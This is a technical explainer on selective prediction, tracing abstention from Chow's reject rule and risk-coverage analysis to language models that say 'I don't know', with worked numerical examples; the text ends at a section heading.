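# Selective prediction: from Chow's reject rule to language models that say "I don't know"

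## What it means for a predictor to abstain

Selective prediction is the study of predictors that may decline to answer when the answer would probably be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that ordinary machine learning models always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be inaccurate. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits returns a digit even when the image shows a coffee stain. A selective predictor can also output "don't know", which is meant to make its remaining answers right more often.

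Cases that a predictor leaves unanswered may still need a decision. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to score loan applications. The model can handle the clear applications and pass the doubtful ones to a slower, more expensive model or to a banker, who may ask for more documents before deciding. Abstaining makes sense when there is a fallback like this, or when giving no answer does less harm than giving a wrong one.

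The older name for this permission to abstain is the reject option, which comes from pattern recognition. Papers on classifiers also use the term "selective classification", which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

### Classifiers, language models and their probabilities

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, or "repay" and "default". Suppose the input is a smudged digit, and that among all smudges exactly like it, the writer meant a 3 in 70% of cases, an 8 in 25% and a 5 in 5%. These true probabilities of the labels given the input are called posterior probabilities. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best guess is 3, and no classifier can be wrong less than 30% of the time on these smudges. Statisticians call the rule that always picks the label with the lowest expected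 loss the Bayes classifier. It requires the posterior probabilities, which are unknown in real problems.

What a neural network offers instead is its softmax output. The last layer of the network computes a raw score z for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(label i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax turns raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that people often treat these numbers as probabilities, and that some researchers object. The objection has merit, because softmax guarantees only that the numbers are positive and sum to 1. A network can still assign 0.99 to a wrong label, or to some label when the input belongs to none of its classes. The largest of the numbers, the maximum softmax probability, is nonetheless the most common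 measure of a classifier's confidence.

A language model chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than from a short list of labels. Given the text so far, the model uses a softmax to assign every token a probability of coming next. A program then picks one token, either the most probable or one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

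A language model gives a probability for each token of an answer, but not a probability that the whole answer is right. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability that the model writes that exact string. For example, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. This differs from the probability that the answer is right, because "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer and split its probability between them. A long correct sentence can also easily score below a short wrong one. Unlike a classifier, a language model needs no separate mechanism for abstaining, because "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens that it can produce like any other answer.

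### The answer, the confidence score and the decision

It helps to take a selective predictor apart. One part produces the answer. Another attaches a confidence score, which is any number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The last part decides whether to release the answer, usually by comparing the score with a confidence threshold, τ. With f(x) for the answer to input x and κ(x) for its score, the whole system is:

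output = f(x) if κ(x) ≥ τ, and "don't know" otherwise

An engineer can change the model, the confidence score or the threshold τ separately. Raising τ makes the system abstain more often without changing its answers. A better confidence score also leaves the answers unchanged, but it lets the system withhold more of the wrong ones. A more accurate model gives better answers, though its confidence scores may get worse.

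For language models there are many candidates for κ. One can take the probability of the least probable token in the answer, sample several answers and measure how far they agree, or ask the model whether its own answer is true. One can also compute a score before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) distinguished P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model can answer the question at all. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on mathematics questions, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B. It measured how well each signal separated the questions the model could solve from those it could not, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The least probable token scored 0.76 and agreement among five answers 0.78. Signals from the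 question alone reached at most 0.57 without special training, but 0.80 when the model was trained to judge its own ability before answering. Using an actual answer therefore seems to help a lot, unless the model has been trained to assess itself without one.

Some systems combine prediction and the decision to abstain in one model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a threshold outside the model with abstention training, which teaches the model itself when to produce "I don't know". A model trained this way has no threshold to adjust afterwards.

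### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a selective predictor performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Let g be 1 when the predictor answers and 0 when it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is then the average of g, and selective risk is the average of ℓ × g, divided by coverage.

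Take ten answers and sort them from most to least confident. From the top they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Lowering the threshold releases them one at a time:

| Answers released | Latest answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
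| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Answering only the top five questions instead of all ten lowers the risk from 40% to 20% and the coverage from 100% to 50%. The improvement comes entirely from the order of the answers. If the system withheld five at random, its risk would stay at 40% on average. If the order were perfect, with all six right answers on top, the system could answer 60% of the questions with no errors. At full coverage the order makes no difference, since the system releases all four mistakes.

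The risk does not fall smoothly as the system abstains more. In the table, six answers give more coverage and less risk than five. Some of this unevenness comes from having only ten answers, where one mistake changes the risk by ten percentage points or more. The plot of risk against coverage, called the risk-coverage curve, is much smoother over thousands of answers, and researchers often summarize it by the area under it.

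Real language models can do much worse than the toy example. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% with a confidence score based on the likelihood of the answer, and 27.1% with a score based on the model's check of its own answer. With error limited to 10%, the model could answer under 1% of the questions using the likelihood score and 46% using the self-check. The self-check was not the better score on every dataset. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its error rate at 80% coverage was 39.5%, compared with 37.5% for a different likelihood-based score.

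Either number alone is easy to game. For example, a system can avoid all errors by never answering. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first does better if we count wrong answers as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%), but the second does better if we count right answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither count shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

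### Calibration and ranking ability

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Ranking ability is how reliably it scores right answers above wrong ones.

Six of the ten answers are right, so a score that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which to withhold. A score that gives each right answer 0.51 and each wrong one 0.49 ranks them perfectly but is very badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) uses essentially this construction to argue that calibration and ranking are independent.

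In practice, too, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation between the two across language model tests was generally low, and in places close to zero. The usual measure of ranking ability in such tests is AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the ten-answer example there are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the right answer ranks higher in 20 of them, so AUROC is 0.83.

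Which property matters depends on how one sets the threshold. A rule that answers the most confident half of the inputs needs only a ranking, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change the answers. A rule that answers when the chance of being right is at least 80% also needs calibration, because otherwise a score of 80% may not correspond to an 80% chance of being right.

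### Abstention and refusal

A language model may also decline a request because fulfilling it would cause harm, and much of the literature calls that abstention too. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) still uses this broad definition and has test questions for each ground. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist. The paper classes a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock as harmful.

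Refusing the lock-picking request has nothing to do with being wrong, though there is a case for grouping it with abstaining out of uncertainty, since the user gets no answer either way. The model may be able to write an excellent tutorial, and a confidence score for its accuracy could be very high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment with human values is hard to model in terms of confidence. The two behaviours should also change differently as models improve, because a more accurate model has fewer reasons to withhold facts but as many reasons as before to withhold dangerous instructions. A benchmark that pools the two could credit a model with knowing its limits when it is only strict about dangerous requests.

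Selective prediction therefore needs a narrower definition of abstention, which is giving no answer, or saying "I don't know", because the answer would probably be wrong. Declining a harmful request is called refusal. The question about *Casino Royale* falls under abstention because a system that picks one of the films may well give the wrong date for the film the user meant.

### Three premises

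The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the field's oldest result, a rule for when to abstain, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The rule is optimal only under three assumptions.

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe Chow's papers as solutions for the case where the underlying distributions are fully known. A real system has only estimates of the probabilities, such as softmax outputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when these estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

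Someone must state how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that this is difficult when the two costs have different physical units. Geifman and El-Yaniv invite the reader to try setting the costs for an autopilot that can hand control back to a driver.

The inputs a system receives in use must come from the same source, in the same proportions, as those for which the probabilities hold. Writers on the subject often leave this premise unstated or include it in the standard assumption that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Using a digit reader built on American handwriting in a French post office would violate the premise.

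In most work since Chow, researchers have tried to keep part of his rule while dropping one or more of these premises.

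## Chow's rule: when rejecting costs less than guessing

In 1957 Chow was working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters from business documents such as cheques. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's paper from that year and its 1970 sequel. The characters were numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink. A machine magnetized the ink, moved the character past a read head and sampled the resulting electrical signal. With perfect printing and noiseless electronics, every 4 would give the same signal, and the machine could pick the stored pattern that fitted best. In practice, print deteriorates and circuits add noise, so a signal can fall between those of a 4 and a 9.

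One remedy was to reject a character whenever the second-best pattern fitted almost as well as the best. Chow described such a scheme but noted that it was not necessarily the best one. To find the best, he used Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, in which every decision has a stated loss in every situation and the right decision is the one with the lowest expected loss. Rejecting a character, which sends it to a second scan or a human inspector, is then another decision with its own loss.

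### Deriving the rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection d, the price of rejection. For a particular input, let m be the largest of the posterior probabilities. Answering with the most probable label costs 1 − m on average, and any other label costs at least as much. Rejecting costs d whatever the true label is. So the system should answer when 1 − m is no larger than d, which gives Chow's rule:

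answer with the most probable label if m ≥ 1 − d, and reject otherwise

The confidence threshold is therefore τ = 1 − d. The smudged digit is a 3 in 70% of cases, so calling it a 3 has an average cost of 0.3. A system should reject it if d is 0.2 and answer if d is 0.4. Because the rule makes the choice with the lowest expected cost for each input, no other rule can have a lower average cost over all inputs.

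Chow also proved a version of the rule for a fixed rejection rate. Among all rules that reject a given share of inputs, the one that rejects the inputs with the lowest top posterior makes the fewest errors. If a bank has enough clerks to inspect 5% of its cheques, it can set the threshold so that 5% fall below it. The bank doesn't have to choose a penalty for rejection, although its threshold implies one.

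If d is too high, the rule never rejects anything. With K classes the posteriors sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K, and the best guess is wrong with probability at most 1 − 1/K. Once d reaches that value, guessing is never worse than rejecting, even when all K classes are equally likely. The limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for the ten digits. A bank that considered rejecting a digit 0.95 times as bad as misreading it would therefore do best to accept the machine's guess every time, even when the digit is illegible.

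### A worked example

Suppose a system measures a number x and must decide which of two equally common classes produced it. In both classes x is normally distributed with variance 1, but the mean is −1 in the first class and +1 in the second. Dividing the second class's density by the first's gives the odds in favour of the second class, e^(2x). The two classes are equally likely at x = 0, and the further x is from 0, the more strongly the odds favour one of them.

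Let d be 0.2, so that the system answers only when the top posterior is at least 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. This happens when 2|x| is at least ln 4, so |x| must be at least 0.693. Any x between −0.693 and 0.693 goes to the fallback.

Without rejection, the system errs whenever x falls on the wrong side of 0, which happens in 15.9% of cases. With rejection, it errs only when x is on the wrong side and more than 0.693 from 0, which happens in 4.5% of cases. It rejects 33.4% of cases. Its average cost drops by about 30%, from 0.159 to 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.334 = 0.112.

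The same calculation for other prices gives:

| Price d | Rejects when \|x\| is below | Wrong (share of all cases) | Rejected | Selective risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | never | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% | 0.159 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 11.5% | 9.8% | 12.7% | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.424 | 7.7% | 20.5% | 9.7% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.693 | 4.5% | 33.4% | 6.8% | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 1.099 | 1.8% | 52.1% | 3.7% | 0.070 |
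| 0.05 | 1.472 | 0.7% | 67.5% | 2.1% | 0.040 |

Selective risk is below d in every row where the system rejects anything. Under Chow's rule it can never exceed d, because each released answer has a probability of at most d of being wrong. It is usually well below d, since most answers are less likely to be wrong than the threshold allows.

Rejection also throws away right answers. At d = 0.2, the system rejects 33.4% of all cases, made up of 11.4% it would have answered wrong and 22.1% it would have answered right. It gives up about two right answers for every error it avoids, which is worthwhile when an error is five times as bad as a rejection.

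### What one more rejection buys

Chow's 1970 paper, which he wrote at IBM, is about the terms of this bargain. Let E be the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly and R the share it rejects. (Selective risk is E divided by 1 − R.) Chow showed that as the threshold moves,

dE/dR = −d

We can see why by lowering the rejection penalty slightly, from d to d − Δ. The system now rejects some inputs that it used to answer. Their top posteriors lie between 1 − d and 1 − d + Δ, so its answers would have been wrong with a probability between d − Δ and d. As Δ shrinks, that probability approaches d. Rejecting another 1% of inputs at this point therefore removes errors on d × 1% of all inputs. An input exactly on the threshold has an error probability of d, so answering it and rejecting it carry the same expected penalty.

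The table supports this. Between d = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the share rejected rises by 18.7 percentage points. A guess on each of those cases would have been wrong with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, so errors should fall by 1.9 to 3.7 points, and they fall by 2.7.

Rejection therefore becomes steadily less effective as more cases are rejected. In the two-class example, the first cases rejected have a 50% chance of error, so rejecting two of them removes one error on average. By the time d is 0.05, removing one error takes twenty more rejections. Eliminating the last few errors thus tends to require many rejections, which Chow remarked matched practical experience.

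The trade-off between errors and rejections need not be smooth, however. Chow gave an example with two equally common classes, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 0.5 and 2.5. Wherever they overlap, the first class has a probability of two thirds. A system can answer every case and get 12.5% wrong, or reject all the overlapping cases, which are 37.5% of the total, and make no errors. It can achieve error rates in between only by rejecting some of the overlapping cases at random.

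The relation between E and R also had a practical use. To count a reading machine's errors, someone must compare its output with the documents, but the machine can count its own rejections. Chow proposed calculating the error rate from the rejections. As d rises from 0, one multiplies each small fall in R by the value of d at which it happens, and the sum of these products is the error rate. The method needs no true labels, but it relies entirely on the machine's probabilities being right.

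### The same rule as an exam

Exams with negative marking pose the same problem in different units. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and a blank earns 0. A candidate whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

points from giving it. This is more than 0 when p(1 + λ) is more than λ, so the candidate should answer when p is above

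τ = λ/(1 + λ)

At exactly τ the two choices are worth the same. Solving for λ gives the penalty that makes a chosen threshold the right one:

λ = τ/(1 − τ)

Chow's 1970 paper shows how to calculate d from any three costs that increase from right answers to rejections to errors. Only one ratio matters, and d is that ratio, the increase in cost from a right answer to a rejection divided by the increase from a right answer to an error. In the exam, the first increase is 1 point and the second is 1 + λ, so d = 1/(1 + λ), and 1 − d is again λ/(1 + λ).

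| Error penalty λ | Threshold τ | Price of rejection d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.01 |

With no penalty the threshold is 0, so a student or a language model should answer every question, even by guessing. The limit for K classes also applies here. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a penalty of 1/3 or less never makes a blank the better choice.

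The penalty for a wrong answer has to grow quickly to justify high confidence thresholds. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% takes two more points of penalty, while raising it from 95% to 99% takes 80 more. People who say they want answers only when a system is 99% sure may not realize that they are treating one error as bad enough to cancel out 99 right answers.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

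Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise are hard to get. In 1972, Fukunaga and Kessell tested what happens without them. They simulated two classes of data with eight measurements each, using statistics from the printed letters A and B. A classifier estimated the means and spread of each class from a limited sample, then applied Chow's rule as if the estimates were exact. In the simulations, the error rate calculated from the rejections was far below the true one.

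One would expect this from overconfidence. A classifier fitted to few examples tends to overestimate how far apart the classes are. It therefore rejects too little, and Chow's formula converts the low reject rate into a low error estimate. So the label-free estimate is least trustworthy when the model is poor, which is when a warning would be most useful. Fukunaga and Kessell found that the deciding factor was the number of training examples per measurement. As a rule of thumb, about ten or more brought average performance reasonably close to the optimum when both classes had the same spread, and somewhat more were needed when the spreads differed.

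Fumera, Roli and Giacinto raised a different objection in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. Estimation errors can put inputs in the wrong order, and then no single threshold gives the best trade-off. Suppose a model overrates class A and underrates class B. It gives A a probability of 0.85 on inputs where the true probability is 0.75, and gives B 0.75 on inputs where the true probability is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the system answers the first group, where it is wrong 25% of the time, and rejects the second, where it would be wrong only 15% of the time. If the threshold is lowered to 0.75, the system answers both groups. Using a separate threshold for each class solves the problem, for example 0.9 when the model's answer is A and 0.7 when it is B.

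The paper's general claim is that for any reject rate, there are class-specific thresholds that make the answers at least as accurate as Chow's rule does. This can hardly be false, because setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule, so the more important question is how much accuracy improves in practice. The paper tests this on satellite-style survey images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where two classifiers labelled each pixel as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. At reject rates up to 20%, class-specific thresholds gave more accurate answers than a single threshold with both classifiers. However, the paper chooses the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels it uses to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will usually fit a given sample better than one, even if the difference is only noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much of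 the gain would remain on new images.

Class-specific thresholds also cannot fix a model that overestimates the probability of class A on some inputs and underestimates it on others, because one threshold for A cannot correct both errors. The alternative is to correct the probabilities themselves, which makes a single threshold optimal again.

One reply to the objection comes from the theory of plug-in rules, which estimate the posteriors and use them in Chow's rule as though they were true. Suppose the estimates are never off by more than some small ε. The estimated expected loss from answering is then off by at most ε, and the loss from rejecting is known exactly. A wrong choice between answering and rejecting therefore adds at most ε to the expected loss, and it can happen only on inputs whose true top posterior lies within ε of the threshold.

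For two classes, Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) showed in *Classification with Reject Option* that the extra cost of a plug-in rule depends on how good the estimates are and on how many inputs lie near the threshold. In the example with two normal distributions, about 15% of cases have a top posterior between 0.75 and 0.85 at d = 0.2, so estimates that were always within 0.05 of the truth would add at most 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 to the average cost of 0.112.

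The two positions are compatible, since a rule can fall short of the optimum and still come close to it. But Herbei and Wegkamp's result is useful only if the estimates are accurate. It assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will face, and the rule's performance approaches the optimum only if the estimates approach the true posteriors as the number of examples grows. A network that gives 0.99 to a wrong label has an ε of nearly 1 on that input, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

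### Whether one price fits every input

A single d assigns one loss to all errors and another to all rejections. Chow did not think this was always reasonable, and his 1957 paper begins with a separate loss for every combination of true character and decision. Misreading a 4 as an asterisk, for example, may be less serious than misreading it as a 9, because an asterisk in the middle of an amount looks wrong. The general rule is to calculate the expected loss of each possible answer and of rejecting, then choose the option with the smallest expected loss. This reduces to one threshold on the top posterior only when all errors share one loss, all rejections another and all right answers a third.

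In medical tests, missing a disease can be worse than raising a false alarm. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) gave the two kinds of error and the two kinds of right answer separate values. The system answers "healthy" when the score is below one threshold, "ill" when it is above a higher one, and rejects in between. In one of his settings, finding a disease is worth 50, correctly clearing a patient 25, a false alarm −50, a missed disease −100 and a rejection −12.5. If the probability of disease is known exactly, answering "healthy" is better than rejecting when that probability is below 30%, and answering "ill" is better when it is above 37.5%. Rejecting is best only in the narrow band between them, well below 50%. If the penalties for both errors are four times as large, the band runs from about 9% to 75%.

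Tortorella tried seven sets of values on a diabetes dataset with 768 patients. In four of them, rejection never helped, because at every probability one of the two answers was worth more than a rejection. In the other three, it raised the average value of the decisions, for example from 9.2 to 16.1 in the setting above. The test set was at most a fifth of the data, so these gains are rough estimates. But the values alone determine whether rejection can help, so one can work that out before collecting any data.

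Costs can also vary between inputs of the same class. Suppose a clerk's inspection costs £1, and misreading a cheque costs £5 if it is small and £100 if it is large. Then d, the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a misreading, is 0.2 for the small cheque and 0.01 for the large one, and the thresholds are 80% and 99%. Chow's derivation still holds, since it handles each input separately and d can change from one to the next. But a single confidence threshold for all cheques no longer works, because a small cheque read with 85% confidence should be accepted, while a large one read with 95% should go to the clerk.

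The standard setup also ignores the quality of the fallback, because it gives every rejection the same cost. If the clerk sometimes misreads digits too, the cost of rejecting a digit is the clerk's time plus the expected cost of the clerk's errors, which are probably most frequent on the digits that are hard for the machine. If nobody can read a stain, paying for an inspection gains nothing.

These refinements all require more numbers, and even a single cost can be hard to specify. Later researchers therefore looked for ways to evaluate abstention without assigning costs.

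### When the inputs change

Posterior probabilities depend on how common each class is, so a rule can stop being optimal when class frequencies change, even if the distribution within each class stays the same. If the second class in the example with two normal distributions now makes up 90% of cases instead of half, a system that keeps the old rule still gets 4.5% of cases wrong and rejects 33.4%, because the symmetry of the example gives both classes the same rates. Its cost stays at 0.112, and its error and reject rates give no sign that the rule is no longer optimal.

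The best rule for the new mixture rejects when x is between −1.79 and −0.41 and answers "second class" for everything above that. It gets 3.0% of cases wrong and rejects 12.1%, at a cost of 0.054. The old rule costs about twice as much, mostly because it sends the clerks many cases that are now easy.

An input may also belong to no known class. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, points out that Chow's rule assumes a complete list of classes, and that systems that read old documents often face broken characters or two characters printed so close together that they touch. Estimated posteriors sum to 1 over the listed classes, so they leave no probability for an input that belongs to none of them.

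This can go badly wrong with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the k training examples most similar to the input. A simple estimate of a class's probability is its share of those k neighbours. An ink blot unlike anything in the training data still has nearest neighbours, and if all of them happen to be 3s, the estimated probability of a 3 is 1. Chow's rule will then accept the blot as a 3, however small the penalty for rejecting.

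Dubuisson and Masson, whose work Dalitz surveys, therefore separated two reasons for rejecting an input. An ambiguity reject, which is Chow's kind, is an input that fits several classes about equally well, while a distance reject is one that lies too far from all the training examples. Distance rejection needs its own threshold, which cannot be derived from Chow's argument because nobody knows the distribution of the unknown class. Dalitz tried a method for detecting distance rejects on two historic prints. It worked well for broken and touching characters but was less reliable at recognizing specks of noise.

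## Risk and coverage: judging abstention without stated costs

Chow's rule requires a cost for rejection, which many users cannot specify. A hospital may know that its radiologists can review 200 of the day's 1,000 scans, or that it will accept at most 2% errors among automated reports, but not how many extra reviews it would do to avoid one missed tumour. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener observed that no single way of stating the goal is right for every application, and proposed studying the trade-off between risk and coverage itself. A user who knows the lowest achievable risk at every level of coverage can find the best operating point for any cost or limit.

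They define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), in which f is an ordinary classifier and g gives each input x a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the system answers. A confidence threshold is the special case in which g(x) is always 0 or 1. With 𝔼 for the average over all inputs the system could receive, and ℓ for the loss of an answer, the coverage and selective risk introduced earlier become:

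coverage: Φ(f, g) = 𝔼[g(X)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = 𝔼[ℓ(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

These averages depend on the unknown distribution of inputs X and labels Y, so we can only estimate them from a test set. The loss ℓ can also differ from the simple choice of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that accuracy is often misleading when some classes are rare or when a system labels every pixel of an image, so a measure of abstention should work with other losses.

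### Two problems with limits instead of prices

The hospital's two requirements lead to different optimization problems. With a risk limit r, it wants the most coverage:

maximize Φ(f, g) subject to R(f, g) ≤ r

With a coverage floor c, which is 80% if radiologists can review 200 scans in 1,000, it wants the least risk:

minimize R(f, g) subject to Φ(f, g) ≥ c

Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. If the true probabilities are known, the system should release the Bayes classifier's answer when its expected loss is below some threshold α and withhold it when the loss is above α. Only the method for finding α differs. Under Chow's rule, α is the loss assigned to a rejection, d. For a coverage floor, as in Chow's own version for a fixed rejection rate, the system answers inputs in order of increasing expected loss until coverage reaches the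 floor. For a risk limit, it follows the same order until the average loss of the released answers reaches the limit.

In the earlier example with two normal distributions, setting the rejection cost d to 0.2 gave a selective risk of 6.8% and a coverage of 66.6%. A user would get the same rule by asking for a selective risk of at most 6.8% or a coverage of at least 66.6%. This rule still releases some answers with almost a 20% chance of being wrong, so limiting the average risk to 6.8% is much weaker than limiting the risk of each answer to 6.8%. A risk limit, like a fixed rejection rate, also implies a value of d. In this example, a limit of 2.1% corresponds to d = 0.05.

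Under a risk limit, it can matter whether the system answers inputs that lie exactly on the threshold, whereas under Chow's rule it makes no difference. In Chow's example with two overlapping classes, answering all the overlapping cases would exceed a risk limit of 5%, and answering none would give less coverage than the limit allows. The best rule answers about 29% of them, for example by choosing at random, and reaches a coverage of 73.5%.

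Two extensions make the result useful for neural networks, whose answers and probabilities are both imperfect. First, it holds for any fixed classifier f, not just the Bayes classifier, provided the system ranks inputs by f's own expected loss. Second, the score only has to put inputs in the same order as that expected loss, and an engineer can then find the threshold from labelled examples. Setting a threshold that reliably keeps risk within the limit on new data is harder.

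### Abstaining so as never to err

The trade-off runs from 100% coverage, where the system is an ordinary classifier, to zero risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could be guaranteed to make no errors and still answer a useful share of inputs.

They showed that it is possible under strong assumptions. Suppose a fixed rule in a known set F of candidate rules determines every label, with no randomness. After seeing the training examples, the learner discards every candidate that gets one of them wrong. The true rule always survives, so when all the survivors give the same label to a new input, that label must be right. The learner answers in that case and abstains when the survivors disagree.

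For example, suppose the label is "yes" whenever a measurement between 0 and 1 exceeds some unknown cutoff. If the largest "no" in the training data is 0.42 and the smallest "yes" is 0.47, every cutoff between them fits the data. The system answers outside this gap and abstains inside it. With 100 training examples drawn uniformly at random, the gap covers about 2% of inputs on average.

No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs than this one. When F is finite and there are m training examples, its coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

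1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |F| is the number of candidate rules. With 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, the system answers at least 92.8% of inputs with 95% probability.

The guarantee can vanish when there are infinitely many candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all the inputs on two facing arcs, with a straight line somewhere between them separating the labels. The lines that fit the training examples agree on a polygon on each side, but each polygon touches its arc only at training points. A new point almost never coincides with a training point, so the system abstains on everything, however many examples it is trained on. This is a worst case, and the same strategy can reach high coverage with enough examples if the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions.

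The assumption of noise-free labels is harder to drop. One mislabelled training example can eliminate the true rule, and the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer. If identical smudges are sometimes a 3 and sometimes an 8, no rule can be right about all of them. For noisy labels, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, set the more modest goal of matching the best rule in the set on the inputs the system answers. They showed that, under certain conditions on the learning problem, this is possible in theory while the share of rejected inputs shrinks as training data grows. But the exact method is computationally hard, so they approximated it. Zero risk is therefore not a realistic target for most systems, which makes the rest of the curve more important.

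### Summarizing the curve

If one system's risk-coverage curve lies below another's at every coverage, it is the better system however heavily rejection is penalized. Often the curves cross, and the better system depends on the coverage at which the user intends to operate. Researchers who want a single ranking usually compute the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). On a test set of n answers, the AURC is the average of the n selective risks obtained by releasing the answers one at a time, from most to least confident.

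For the ten answers tabulated earlier, this gives

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 2/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10) / 10 = 0.189

If all six right answers were ranked first, the first six risks would be 0 and the last four would be 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, giving an AURC of 0.113. Random order would give 0.4 on average, because the expected risk is 40% at every coverage. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random.

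Even a perfect confidence score has an AURC above zero when the model makes mistakes, because full coverage includes them all. Excess AURC subtracts this unavoidable part, which here gives 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. The result still depends on the model's accuracy, although the subtraction is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking. On a large test set, a random score has an excess AURC of about 0.31 if the model is 60% accurate and about 0.09 if it is 90% accurate, even though it is equally useless in both cases. Excess AURC is therefore safe only for comparing scores attached to the same answers, and it ranks those scores exactly as AURC does because it subtracts the same number from each.

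Users with a definite accuracy requirement can read one point off the curve instead. Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of inputs the system can answer while meeting an accuracy target. In the ten-answer example, it is 60% for a target of 80%, and a perfect ranking would raise it to 70%. This measure is easier to explain to a hospital than the area under the curve, but it can be unstable. Raising the target from 83% to 84% halves the coverage from 60% to 30%, because six answers with one error are 83.3% accurate and no larger set is as accurate. Such jumps are smaller with thousands of test answers, except at strict targets, where a few confident errors can still determine the result.

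### The case against AURC

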